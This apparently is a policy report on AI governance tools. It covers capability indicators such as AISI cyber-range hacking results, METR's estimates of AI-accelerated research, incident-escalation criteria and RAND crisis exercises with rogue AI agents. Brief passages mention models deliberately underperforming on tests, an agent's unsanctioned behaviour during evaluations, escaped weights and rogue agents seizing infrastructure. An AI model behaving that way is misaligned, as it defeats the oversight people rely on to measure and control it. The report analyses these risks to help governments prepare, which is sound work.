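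By contrast, the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* urges governments to pair scenario exercises with "specific, quantified projections" that can inform decisions directly. The best argument for this is that planners without numbers still judge which futures matter but don't state how likely they think each one is, as when Britain's health department dropped two of GO-Science's scenarios. If the department had assigned Open Frontier a probability of 5%, somebody might have objected.

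Groups of forecasters often give good probabilities when there are many outcomes to learn from. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events occurred. But the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, which is discouraging for disaster forecasting.

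The case for using numerical estimates seems stronger, as long as planners start from the decision they have to make. They can work out the probability at which a measure would pay for itself, such as the 20% for the hospital networks, and then check whether credible estimates fall above or below it. If the estimates fall on both sides, averaging them won't settle the question, and ministers should know that their decision depends on whose estimates they believe.

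### Forecasts and policy decisions

There is no well-documented case of a government changing an AI policy because a forecast changed. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, the restriction that later worried Australian ministers. There is no sign that a forecast prompted the order. The order didn't count as a "yes" under the panel's rules because the models had already been released.

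These estimates lack influence, probably in part because no government has publicly tied an action to any of them. If LEAP's estimate for a major AI-driven disaster doubled next month, no official would be obliged to respond.

Most of the questions also concern what AI will do, but a minister needs to know what difference a policy would make. The institute has published some preliminary forecasts, made by AI models, that assume particular policies, but these are easy to misinterpret. Governments are more likely to restrict AI when it already looks dangerous, so forecasters might give a higher chance of catastrophe in futures with restrictions than without them, even if they all believed that restrictions reduce the risk.

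## Monitoring indicators of AI hacking ability and AI-accelerated research

A probability estimate seldom obliges anyone to act, but a government or company can commit in advance to act when an indicator reaches a set level. Two indicators changed a lot in 2026: the ability of AI models to break into computer networks, and how much AI speeds up the development of new models.

### What makes an indicator useful

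An indicator has to be measurable, so that two people with the same evidence arrive at the same reading. The number of attempts out of ten in which a model takes over a particular test network meets this standard, unlike "models are getting good at hacking". The indicator should also change before the harm occurs. A count of hospitals that AI-run attacks had already shut down would come too late. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy explain in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (2025) that the purpose of warning is to give policymakers as much time as possible to respond.

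An indicator should also be hard to game. A company that tests its own models can choose tests that give favorable results, and a capable model might perform badly on purpose. The indicator also needs a trigger level and a named person who must act when the reading reaches it.

Officials can draw on capability tests, incident counts and signs of use. Capability tests measure what a model can do under set conditions. Testers can run them before a company releases the model, so they give the earliest warning, but success in a test doesn't mean anyone will use the ability. Incident counts cover events such as the break-in by OpenAI's test agents in July 2026. They are hard to dismiss, but they come late, and a count can rise just because more people report incidents. Signs of use, such as how much of a company's code AI writes, show how much AI is used in real work, but usually only the company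 has the data.

### The UK's simulated company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability on simulated networks that it calls cyber ranges. A model starts with access to one part of the network and has to work through a chain of steps without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps showed that a weaker model could already get halfway, which a pass-or-fail score would have hidden.

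OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the network, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A newer version of Mythos Preview then beat a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports. In December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest company network.

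| Model | Simulated network | Full successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Small company | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Small company | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Small company | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Industrial control system | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Hardest company | Every completed run |

AISI had not planted a way into the hardest network, so both models had to do original security research. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was only $168.

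The models might do worse against a well-run company. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI also acknowledges that its ranges have no penalties for setting off alerts, so a model can succeed without being stealthy.

Ten attempts are also too few to distinguish models with similar success rates. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.9^10), so "first full success" is a sensitive trigger. That seems appropriate, because an attacker who can easily retry needs to succeed only once.

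The December result leaves AISI with a different problem. Once models beat the hardest network every time, the test can't measure further improvement until AISI adds defenders or builds something harder. Other tests can still measure improvement. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither solved any at the top level. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 14% of the easy challenges, so human labels of difficulty are evidently a poor guide to what is difficult for models. A trigger set at the first hard challenge solved could therefore have fired before one set at the first easy challenge solved.

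### What the readings led to

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April, citing its hacking ability, but gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. These organisations had roughly two months' head start before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. Fable 5 had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Other companies were catching up in any case, as GPT-5.5's result on the small network showed.

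In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend. It was unclear how much Mythos improved the ability to find flaws in practice. These findings support the decision to restrict access to Mythos more strongly than they support the hopes for Project Glasswing, because defenders mainly need to find flaws so they can fix them.

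Under OpenAI's own threshold, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule this level out, and it stepped up testing of its safeguards and security controls. Acting before the level is confirmed is sensible when tests are imprecise, since waiting for proof would use up the warning time.

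The British government's response consisted mainly of warnings. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revision raised the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold, and newer models have exceeded the projections. AISI also warned that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, so officials can't limit their tests to models that developers train for hacking. In December, when GPT-6.2 Astra was already on sale, AISI said its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

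Testing carries its own risks. AISI has published an incident report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of its routine cyber tests, and in October it described changes to how it secures its evaluations.

### The dispute over AI-accelerated research

If AI speeds up AI research, every other indicator will move faster and governments will have less time between a warning and the harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to extra computing power.

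METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes from an index that combines many test scores. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives most of the figures below, and Lorica gives the one that includes other companies' models.

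| Way of calculating the speed-up | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| Allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Changing the assumed spread of task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the increase. It subjectively estimated that about 80% of the current speed-up was due to AI.

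Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In early November it told investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its 9 November report on Claude Mythos 5.2, it said that this model didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026) argues in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading.

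Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks observed progress had already crossed the threshold. METR and the policy use different baselines, which makes this less certain. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 10 points a year in METR's baseline period and gain 19 now, a ratio of 1.9. If their fastest sustained pace before AI helped much was 13 points a year, the ratio under the policy would be only about 1.5. METR also warned that a slow stretch before late 2025 could exaggerate the increase.

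### From busy researchers to faster progress

Signs of use measure something different from what such calculations estimate. In informal polls that October, the average answer from Anthropic's staff was that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra explains how this could fit with progress becoming only twice as fast. Models improve through extra training compute and through better methods. If each supplied half of past progress and compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Methods depend on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, tripling the rate takes 3² = 9 times as much effective labour. Cotra estimates the required increase in labour at 4 to 9 times at the start of the acceleration and perhaps 10 times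 now, since the easiest ideas are found first.

The match with the staff's figure is striking, but it is weak evidence because people voted with emoji reactions in a chat channel. Anthropic employees reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated the true figure at about 1.55. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the small sample and wording of a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

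Code output is a firmer measure, though it also needs converting. In July, METR (2026) started from an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors produced. Its model uses two equations:

- U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))
- M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

Here U is the speed-up of a researcher's work as a whole, g is the speed-up in coding, M is the rise in code output, β is the weight of coding in the work, and σ measures how easily coding can replace other tasks. Suppose coding has half the weight (β = 0.5) and code output rises eightfold (M = 8). U is then about 2.7 if coding replaces other tasks poorly (σ = 0.5), 2.8 in the middle case (σ = 1, where U = g^β) and 2.9 if it replaces them easily (σ = 2). In all three cases, eight times as much code makes the researcher less than three times as fast. The result hardly depends on σ, which nobody can observe directly, but it does depend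 on β.

### Triggers that rest on company data

Anthropic's threshold is part of an if-then commitment, which is a developer's own version of "monitor and adapt". Such a commitment specifies who will act and how, without requiring anyone to predict when action will be needed. Researchers first proposed the idea for countries, and Mengesha and colleagues want governments to verify and enforce developers' versions. They point out that thresholds currently differ substantially between companies and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a company has crossed one.

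In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", though in the private version of the same report it thought a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In November, readers learned that METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

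Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators considered most informative, to avoid helping other developers accelerate. This reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would be useful to competitors. But even full disclosure might not have settled the question, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

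The second half of the threshold, about the cause of the speed-up, is even harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic interviewed the people involved in the earlier jump in Mythos Preview's abilities and attributed it to human research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's admission that these interviews were its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate publicly.

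A trigger that counts expected progress has the advantage of firing earlier, but it also turns the indicator into a forecast. Outsiders could hold Anthropic to that forecast only if the company stated how much progress it expected and by when. The company's incentives are also unclear. Crossing a safety threshold can bring costly obligations, but reporting it in a share prospectus also suggests to investors that the company's technology is advancing quickly. Anthropic can also rewrite the trigger, and it brought three versions of its policy into force between 29 April and 8 July 2026.

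Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause on 30 November in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This is a substantial step, but the pause doesn't by itself stop a company from using new models in its own research, where the acceleration happens. Public models are a poor guide to that research. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full evidence.

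In a less confrontational arrangement, the evaluator would report confidentially to a government official with the power to act. This would protect trade secrets without letting the company decide what the official sees.

### Escalating an incident

Officials need rules for deciding how far up to report an AI incident. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria, which assessors apply in order.

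Assessors first ask whether AI was a cause and whether the incident falls within the rules' scope. They then check for three events that call for immediate escalation even if nobody has been hurt: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the removal of a model's weights, and loss of control by the developer. If none of these applies, they look for earlier incidents with the same root cause and judge them together. They then rate the type and severity of the harm, and ask whether it is spreading across borders and whether it is irreversible. The last criterion covers near-misses that reveal a weakness elsewhere. For each incident, governments then coordinate internationally ("escalate"), share information or offer support ("alert"), or take no international action ("discard").

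The escaped model described earlier would go straight to "escalate" because its weights had left the developer's control. Under California's reporting law, by contrast, stolen weights count as a critical incident only if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage.

The team tried the criteria on ten incidents and escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. The criteria worked well for distinct events, such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool. They worked less well for harm that builds up from many small cases. Users of the chatbot Grok created about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, each of which might look minor on its own. Grouping the images into one incident solved part of the problem, but the criteria require severity level 4 at that stage, and the incident reached only level 3 in any single category of harm.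 The decision to escalate it therefore seems to have relied partly on the assessors' judgement.

Gomez and colleagues trace missed incidents to four features of current rules:

- They wait for confirmed harm when the developer can see only the dangerous event.
- They judge incidents one at a time.
- They use legal terms that nobody can measure in a company's data.
- They look for separate events when some harms go on continuously.

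OpenAI estimates, for example, that about 500,000 people a week show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking while using ChatGPT. A trigger that responded to any such harm would always be on. The researchers suggest following the example of banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Companies would first have to agree on definitions and then measure continuously.

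The trial was modest, since the same team wrote the rules, picked the incidents and graded the results. The team also discarded a troubling case in which OpenAI allegedly didn't alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The case fails the first criterion because AI didn't cause the attack, even though the company may have had a warning that could have saved lives.

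### A trigger table

A British trigger table for these risks might look like this. The levels, actions and owners are illustrative.

| Indicator | Level | Action | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model's success on AISI's small company network | First full success | Warn infrastructure operators within a week and start the slowest defensive work | Head of the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Any model's success on AISI's hardest network | Half of attempts | Ask the developer to limit access until AISI has tested its safeguards | Technology secretary |
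| An open-weight model's success on the small network | First full success | Put hospitals and power companies on heightened alert | Head of the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Research speed at a frontier developer | Independent estimate of 1.5 times the earlier pace, in two successive quarters | Begin monthly confidential briefings from the evaluator | Director of AISI |
| Model weights outside the developer's control | One confirmed case, with or without harm | Contact cloud providers and call a crisis meeting the same day | Cabinet Office minister |

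The first trigger would have been met in April 2026 and the second in December, so any defence that takes longer than about eight months to build had to start by the first reading. The third row needs its own trigger because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after release. In AISI's 2025 tests, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones, and the gap has since narrowed.

The fourth trigger would still need a second reading. Requiring two readings protects against a fluke, but it adds a three-month delay while the research may be speeding up. The outcome would also depend on the method, since METR's main figure of 1.9 passes the level but the figure of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, does not. Officials would have to specify the baseline, the set of models and the calculation before seeing any results.

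Requiring more evidence before acting reduces false alarms but misses more real dangers. Suppose two indicators each catch a real danger 80% of the time and give a false alarm 20% of the time, and that their errors are independent. A government that waits for both gets false alarms only 4% of the time but catches just 64% of real dangers. If it acts on either, it catches 96% but gets false alarms 36% of the time. It makes sense to accept frequent false alarms when the response is a phone call or a warning letter, and to require more evidence before restricting a product. However, indicators that rely on the same company's data tend to fail together, so a second one adds less protection than these figures suggest.

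Missed signals may become more common as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A low reading could then mean either that a model is safe or that the test no longer works. A trigger table should require its owner to replace a test once models solve nearly all of it.

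People will still disagree about whether an indicator has reached its threshold, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that such disputes can block coordinated action. One remedy is OpenAI's rule, which treats a threshold as crossed whenever the evaluator can't rule it out. But as tests become too easy for new models, evaluators will be able to rule out less, and every new model will count as crossing the threshold. The named owner therefore also needs the authority to decide disputed cases by a fixed date, with precautions that impose little burden in force until then.

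## RAND's crisis exercises with American and European officials

Officials can use a trigger to decide when to act, but they also need plans and tools for acting. RAND looks for missing plans and tools by putting people through simulated AI crises. In October 2025, Girven, a RAND researcher, reported that RAND had run 52 exercises in about a year, using nine scenarios. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. The exercises are good at showing what a group of people would want in a crisis, but they are much weaker evidence of how many officials would want it or whether it would help.

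### How to run a "Day After" exercise

Each exercise takes two hours and needs ten to sixteen players. Players do no preparation, so RAND can recruit busy people and repeat the exercise with many groups. In the American version, players usually act as members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. Each player represents an office, such as the Treasury, but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has led it.

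A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. The organisers also need an expert to brief the players and a dedicated notetaker. The organisers set the crisis 12 to 18 months ahead and tell players to assume that technology, politics and the weaknesses of existing systems are much as they are today, apart from any changes in the scenario. This keeps the discussion on powers and tools that a government could plausibly have by then.

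The steps below are RAND's, and the timings are illustrative.

| Step | Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 10 | The facilitator assigns offices and explains the setting |
| Turn 1 briefing | 10 | The expert presents intelligence reports and public information, and players ask questions |
| Turn 1 discussion | 35 | Players agree on objectives, discuss options from their fictional staff and make a recommendation to the president |
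| Turn 2 briefing | 10 | The expert reports that the crisis has become worse or taken an unexpected direction |
| Turn 2 discussion | 35 | Players make a new recommendation and reconsider the first one |
| Backcast (optional) | 20 | Players ask what could have prevented the crisis or limited the damage |

On this timetable, 13 players would each have about five minutes to speak in the two main discussions, which is enough time to notice that a plan is missing but not to write one.

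Analysts then sort the notes into key issues, government capabilities and playbooks. Suppose the player representing the State Department says she can't decide whether to phone Beijing until she knows who attacked. From this, the notetaker could infer a key issue (who attacked), a government capability (tracing an attack quickly) and a playbook (what to say to Beijing in each case). The analysts compare the notes from several runs and pick out items to work on before a real crisis. Intelligence agencies can study a key issue, engineers can build a capability, and officials can write and test a playbook.

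### A format from the nuclear age

RAND first used the format to study the spread of nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four scenarios with 239 participants, including military officers, congressional staff, analysts and journalists. Teams of 6 to 12 first advised the president on "the day of" a change in the nuclear balance, such as the loss of central control over the Soviet arsenal. They then dealt with "the day after" someone used a nuclear weapon. Finally, they went back months or years to "the day before" to consider policies that might have prevented the crisis. Each step ended with a memo to the president.

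The researchers had considered and rejected several other methods. A literature review would have covered only people who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. They worried that a questionnaire would produce percentages that looked more precise than they were. Games between opposing teams could each unfold differently, which would make the results hard to compare. Some games about AI competition, such as Intelligence Rising, accept that drawback so that players face opponents who react.

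RAND writes turn 2 of a Day After exercise in advance, so the crisis gets worse even if the players made excellent decisions in turn 1.

In 1995 RAND used the format for cyberattacks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson 1996) describes an exercise that the team ran six times in five months, changing it as they went. In the scenario, set around the year 2000, Iran threatened Saudi Arabia and attacked American and Saudi computer networks. The team had also considered a Chinese attack on Taiwan, a smuggling plot by Russian criminals and a revolution in Mexico. They chose the Persian Gulf partly because senior players already knew the region and would find the crisis credible. The same reasoning applies to AI exercises, since players who must learn about a new technology in two hours shouldn't also have to learn about an unfamiliar conflict.

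The players in 1995 found that the government might not know an attack was under way or who was behind it. They doubted that shutting down infrastructure would work as a defence, or would even be possible in a crisis. They also wanted someone in the president's office to take charge of the problem. The first two difficulties came up again 30 years later, but RAND's main AI exercise on cyberattacks produced no finding about who should lead, possibly because its players start with a chair and all the right departments in the room. The 1995 exercises always went back to "the day before", when someone would still have had to arrange that, but going back is optional in the AI exercise.

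### Robot Insurgency, turn by turn

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In turn 1, set in late 2025 or early 2026, a cyberattack has taken over vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss whom to blame, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

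The response depended on who was behind the attack, which created a dilemma over China. Smith and colleagues report that players who suspected that China was responsible wanted to deter or pre-empt it in places such as the Taiwan Strait, while an attack by terrorists would have called for a broad coalition that included China.

Fear of further attacks made the players more willing to take aggressive and disruptive action. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included stronger cyber defences, plans to disable dangerous robots and vehicles, and the isolation of data centres that might be compromised. Isolating data centres is a doubtful example of a no-regret measure, because the players would have to choose which ones to cut off before they knew how the attack worked, and cutting off an uncompromised one could stop a hospital or a payment system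 from working.

Turn 2 begins a week later. Investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want. Players asked for an analysis of the agents' motives, a way to talk to them and ways to attack them. The attacks players suggested ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

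Two groups also debated whether to ask civilians to destroy hazardous machines. Some players thought the danger might justify it, while others pointed out that vigilantes could wreck equipment the government needed to end the crisis. Neither group reached agreement, but both wanted a plan for public messages.

### Who took part

RAND invited people from agencies that work on AI, and then from agencies whose security duties AI might affect. Officials were a minority of the players. They came from the intelligence agencies and the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce, and some had been deputy secretaries.

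| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals (top officials) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Officials made up 17 of the 50 players, and 11 of those officials played in the fourth run. In the other three runs, 33 of the 39 players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The third run had nine junior analysts and one person with government experience.

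RAND wanted a broad mix of players because advanced AI could affect many areas. Analysts may well understand the technology better than a typical cabinet secretary, but their responses are weak evidence of what officials know or would do under pressure. The evidence that officials found a particular gap comes mostly from one two-hour meeting.

### What the players lacked

Smith and colleagues list seven key issues, seven main capabilities and five playbooks. For many items, they also report how many groups raised them.

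| What players wanted | Runs that raised it |
|---|---|
| Fast attribution of AI-enabled attacks | 4 |
| Targeted shutdown of robots, vehicles and control systems | 4 |
| Backups for critical infrastructure | 4 |
| Ways to attack rogue AI agents | 4 |
| International cooperation, including with China | 4 |
| A plan to keep developing AI for cyber defence during an attack | 4 |
| Plans for public messages | 2 |
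| Communications that the agents could not compromise | 1 |

A targeted shutdown turned out to require a lot of preparation. The government would first have to know which machines are in use in the country and which are most at risk. It would then need help from the companies, some of them foreign, that make and run the machines. Some players thought the shutdown switches would have to be physical parts of each machine, because an agent that controlled the software could ignore a remote command. Two groups also discussed the implications for security and civil rights. A network of remote switches would attract attackers, since capturing it would let them turn off everything at once.

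Players also wanted the government to be able to capture a copy of a rogue agent and analyse it quickly. This would help officials trace the attack, tell an accident from a deliberate act and design countermeasures. Players weren't sure whether the government should build its own team or arrange emergency help from AI companies, which employ most of the experts. Either team would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information about what the agents were doing.

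For China, they wanted a back channel (a private line of communication) set up in advance, so that both sides would already have discussed the danger of rogue agents. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. The two requests are compatible but hard to combine, because if the United States moved forces as a deterrent, China might take this as preparation for an attack just as Washington was asking for its help.

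The number of runs in which an item came up is a poor measure of its importance. Only one of the four groups pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks. If they had, officials would struggle to coordinate a shutdown with companies or to reach Beijing, so much of the rest of the list depends on this item.

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread as far as they had in turn 2. This suggests that measures that have to be in place beforehand, such as backups and secure communications, are more valuable than new ways to counterattack.

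### Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift

RAND ran the Two Moonshots exercise six times. In turn 1, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. In turn 2, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold amounting to AGI and asks the government for support.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players first had to decide whether to believe the technical claims, then debated what was holding American companies back. They often favoured more investment and looser energy regulations, and suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

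The players' advice depended heavily on what they already feared. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hinder China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players also disagreed about what AGI was, which affected how much time they thought they had. Those who expected a lasting advantage for whoever built it first wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures. The same scenario could produce different recommendations with a different mix of players. They disagreed less about the gaps, which were the government's ability to assess AI progress at home and abroad and a framework for dealing with the leading companies.

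Viral Uplift had ten runs and 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether AI strengthened existing biological threats or changed them fundamentally, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. They also discussed when to escalate and how to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress.

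*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Surveillance would also help against a natural outbreak, so a government could justify paying for it without settling the argument about AI. Players also wanted to monitor the spread of AI-enabled weapons and strengthen intelligence work. ThinkTankWeekly's summary adds that containing advanced AI capabilities looked infeasible, and that players preferred to build resilience through medical countermeasures and partnerships with companies.

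The series also includes a scenario called Cyber Surprise. Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift together account for 20 of the hundreds of runs that RAND has held.

### FlowGPT and the European exercises

RAND's European branch worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, to run exercises in the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of the Cabinet. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues published the findings in July 2026 in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

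In the crisis, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. Officials also have no reliable way to test the model and must depend on the developer's own assessment of the risk. In turn 2, a rival releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Criminals can switch to it, so the government's influence over FlowGPT's developer is now of little use.

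Players argued about whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. Some proposed simulated attacks on critical systems to find their weaknesses. They also saw the crisis as a chance to get money and political support for lasting improvements.

The exercises produced six priorities. The last column of the table is an assessment of how well each would work in turn 2, not a finding of the exercises.

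| Priority | What went wrong without it | Value against the open-weight rival |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis | Players debated what they were facing instead of responding | Unchanged |
| Regular reviews of cyber defences | Agencies didn't know which systems were most exposed, so they couldn't decide what to protect first | Higher, because defence is the main option left |
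| Independent capacity to test models | The government couldn't judge the risk with confidence | Higher, because officials can download the model and test it themselves |
| Targeted crisis messages | Broad warnings and silence were less useful than practical advice for those most exposed | Unchanged |
| International frameworks that can start quickly | Negotiations were too slow | Depends on whether the developer's country takes part |
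| Regular information from developers | The government knew only what the developer chose to share | Low, unless the rival wants public money or contracts |

The thresholds matter most because the other measures can't begin until somebody decides there is a crisis. That decision was hard in the FlowGPT scenario because criminals attack companies and hospitals all the time. AI made the attacks faster and more numerous, but there was no obvious moment when a routine problem became a national one.

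A government could set a threshold for harm, such as essential services failing in three regions within a week. It could set a second threshold for pace, such as serious attacks doubling in a week, which might give an earlier warning. Both figures are invented, and a government would need to know the normal number of attacks before choosing its own.

Agreeing on the level in advance also guards against ministers' self-interest. A government that had promoted FlowGPT would be tempted to call the attacks routine for as long as possible. This would be harder if it had already published a definition of a crisis.

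The exercise probably missed part of the problem, though. The players debated whether they faced a national crisis while acting as the Cabinet, so in the scenario somebody had already judged the attacks serious enough for ministers. In reality, an official at a cyber agency might have to make the first decision days or weeks earlier, and that official needs a threshold at least as much as the ministers do.

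### Gaps that recur

| Gap | Robot Insurgency | Two Moonshots | Viral Uplift | FlowGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging AI systems independently | Analyse a rogue agent | Check a claim to have built AGI | Judge how much AI adds to biological threats | Test the model without relying on its developer |
| Working with companies | Shut machines down with their makers | Agree on a framework with leading AI companies | Form partnerships on countermeasures | Obtain regular information from developers |
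| Dealing with other countries | Open a back channel to China | Choose between racing China and seeking an understanding | Monitor who is acquiring weapons | Prepare frameworks that can start quickly |
| Limiting the damage | Build backups and secure communications | – | Improve surveillance and countermeasures | Review cyber defences |

Governments lack independent technical judgement in all four scenarios. In Two Moonshots, a company that wants public support has reason to exaggerate what its model can do, while in FlowGPT, a company whose model is helping criminals has reason to play it down. A government with its own testers could check both claims.

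Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) reached a similar view in separate RAND research, *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*. They recommend expanding the pool of AI experts in government, making critical infrastructure more resilient and running more wargames.

The overlap is partly due to the scenarios' design. Each one presents players with an AI development they don't fully understand, so it is unsurprising that they asked for experts. But players would probably face the same problem in a real crisis, and the same small team of testers would be useful in all four scenarios. That makes the team a better candidate for early spending than a tool useful in only one.

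### How far to trust the findings

Between runs, RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency and the options it offered players, to sharpen the discussion. That is a reasonable way to improve an exercise, but it means the four runs weren't repeats of one experiment. If an early group argued about attribution and the designers then made the choice about it starker, later groups would be more likely to argue about it too. The only run made up entirely of officials was also the last, so any difference between it and the earlier runs could have come from the players or from the revised script.

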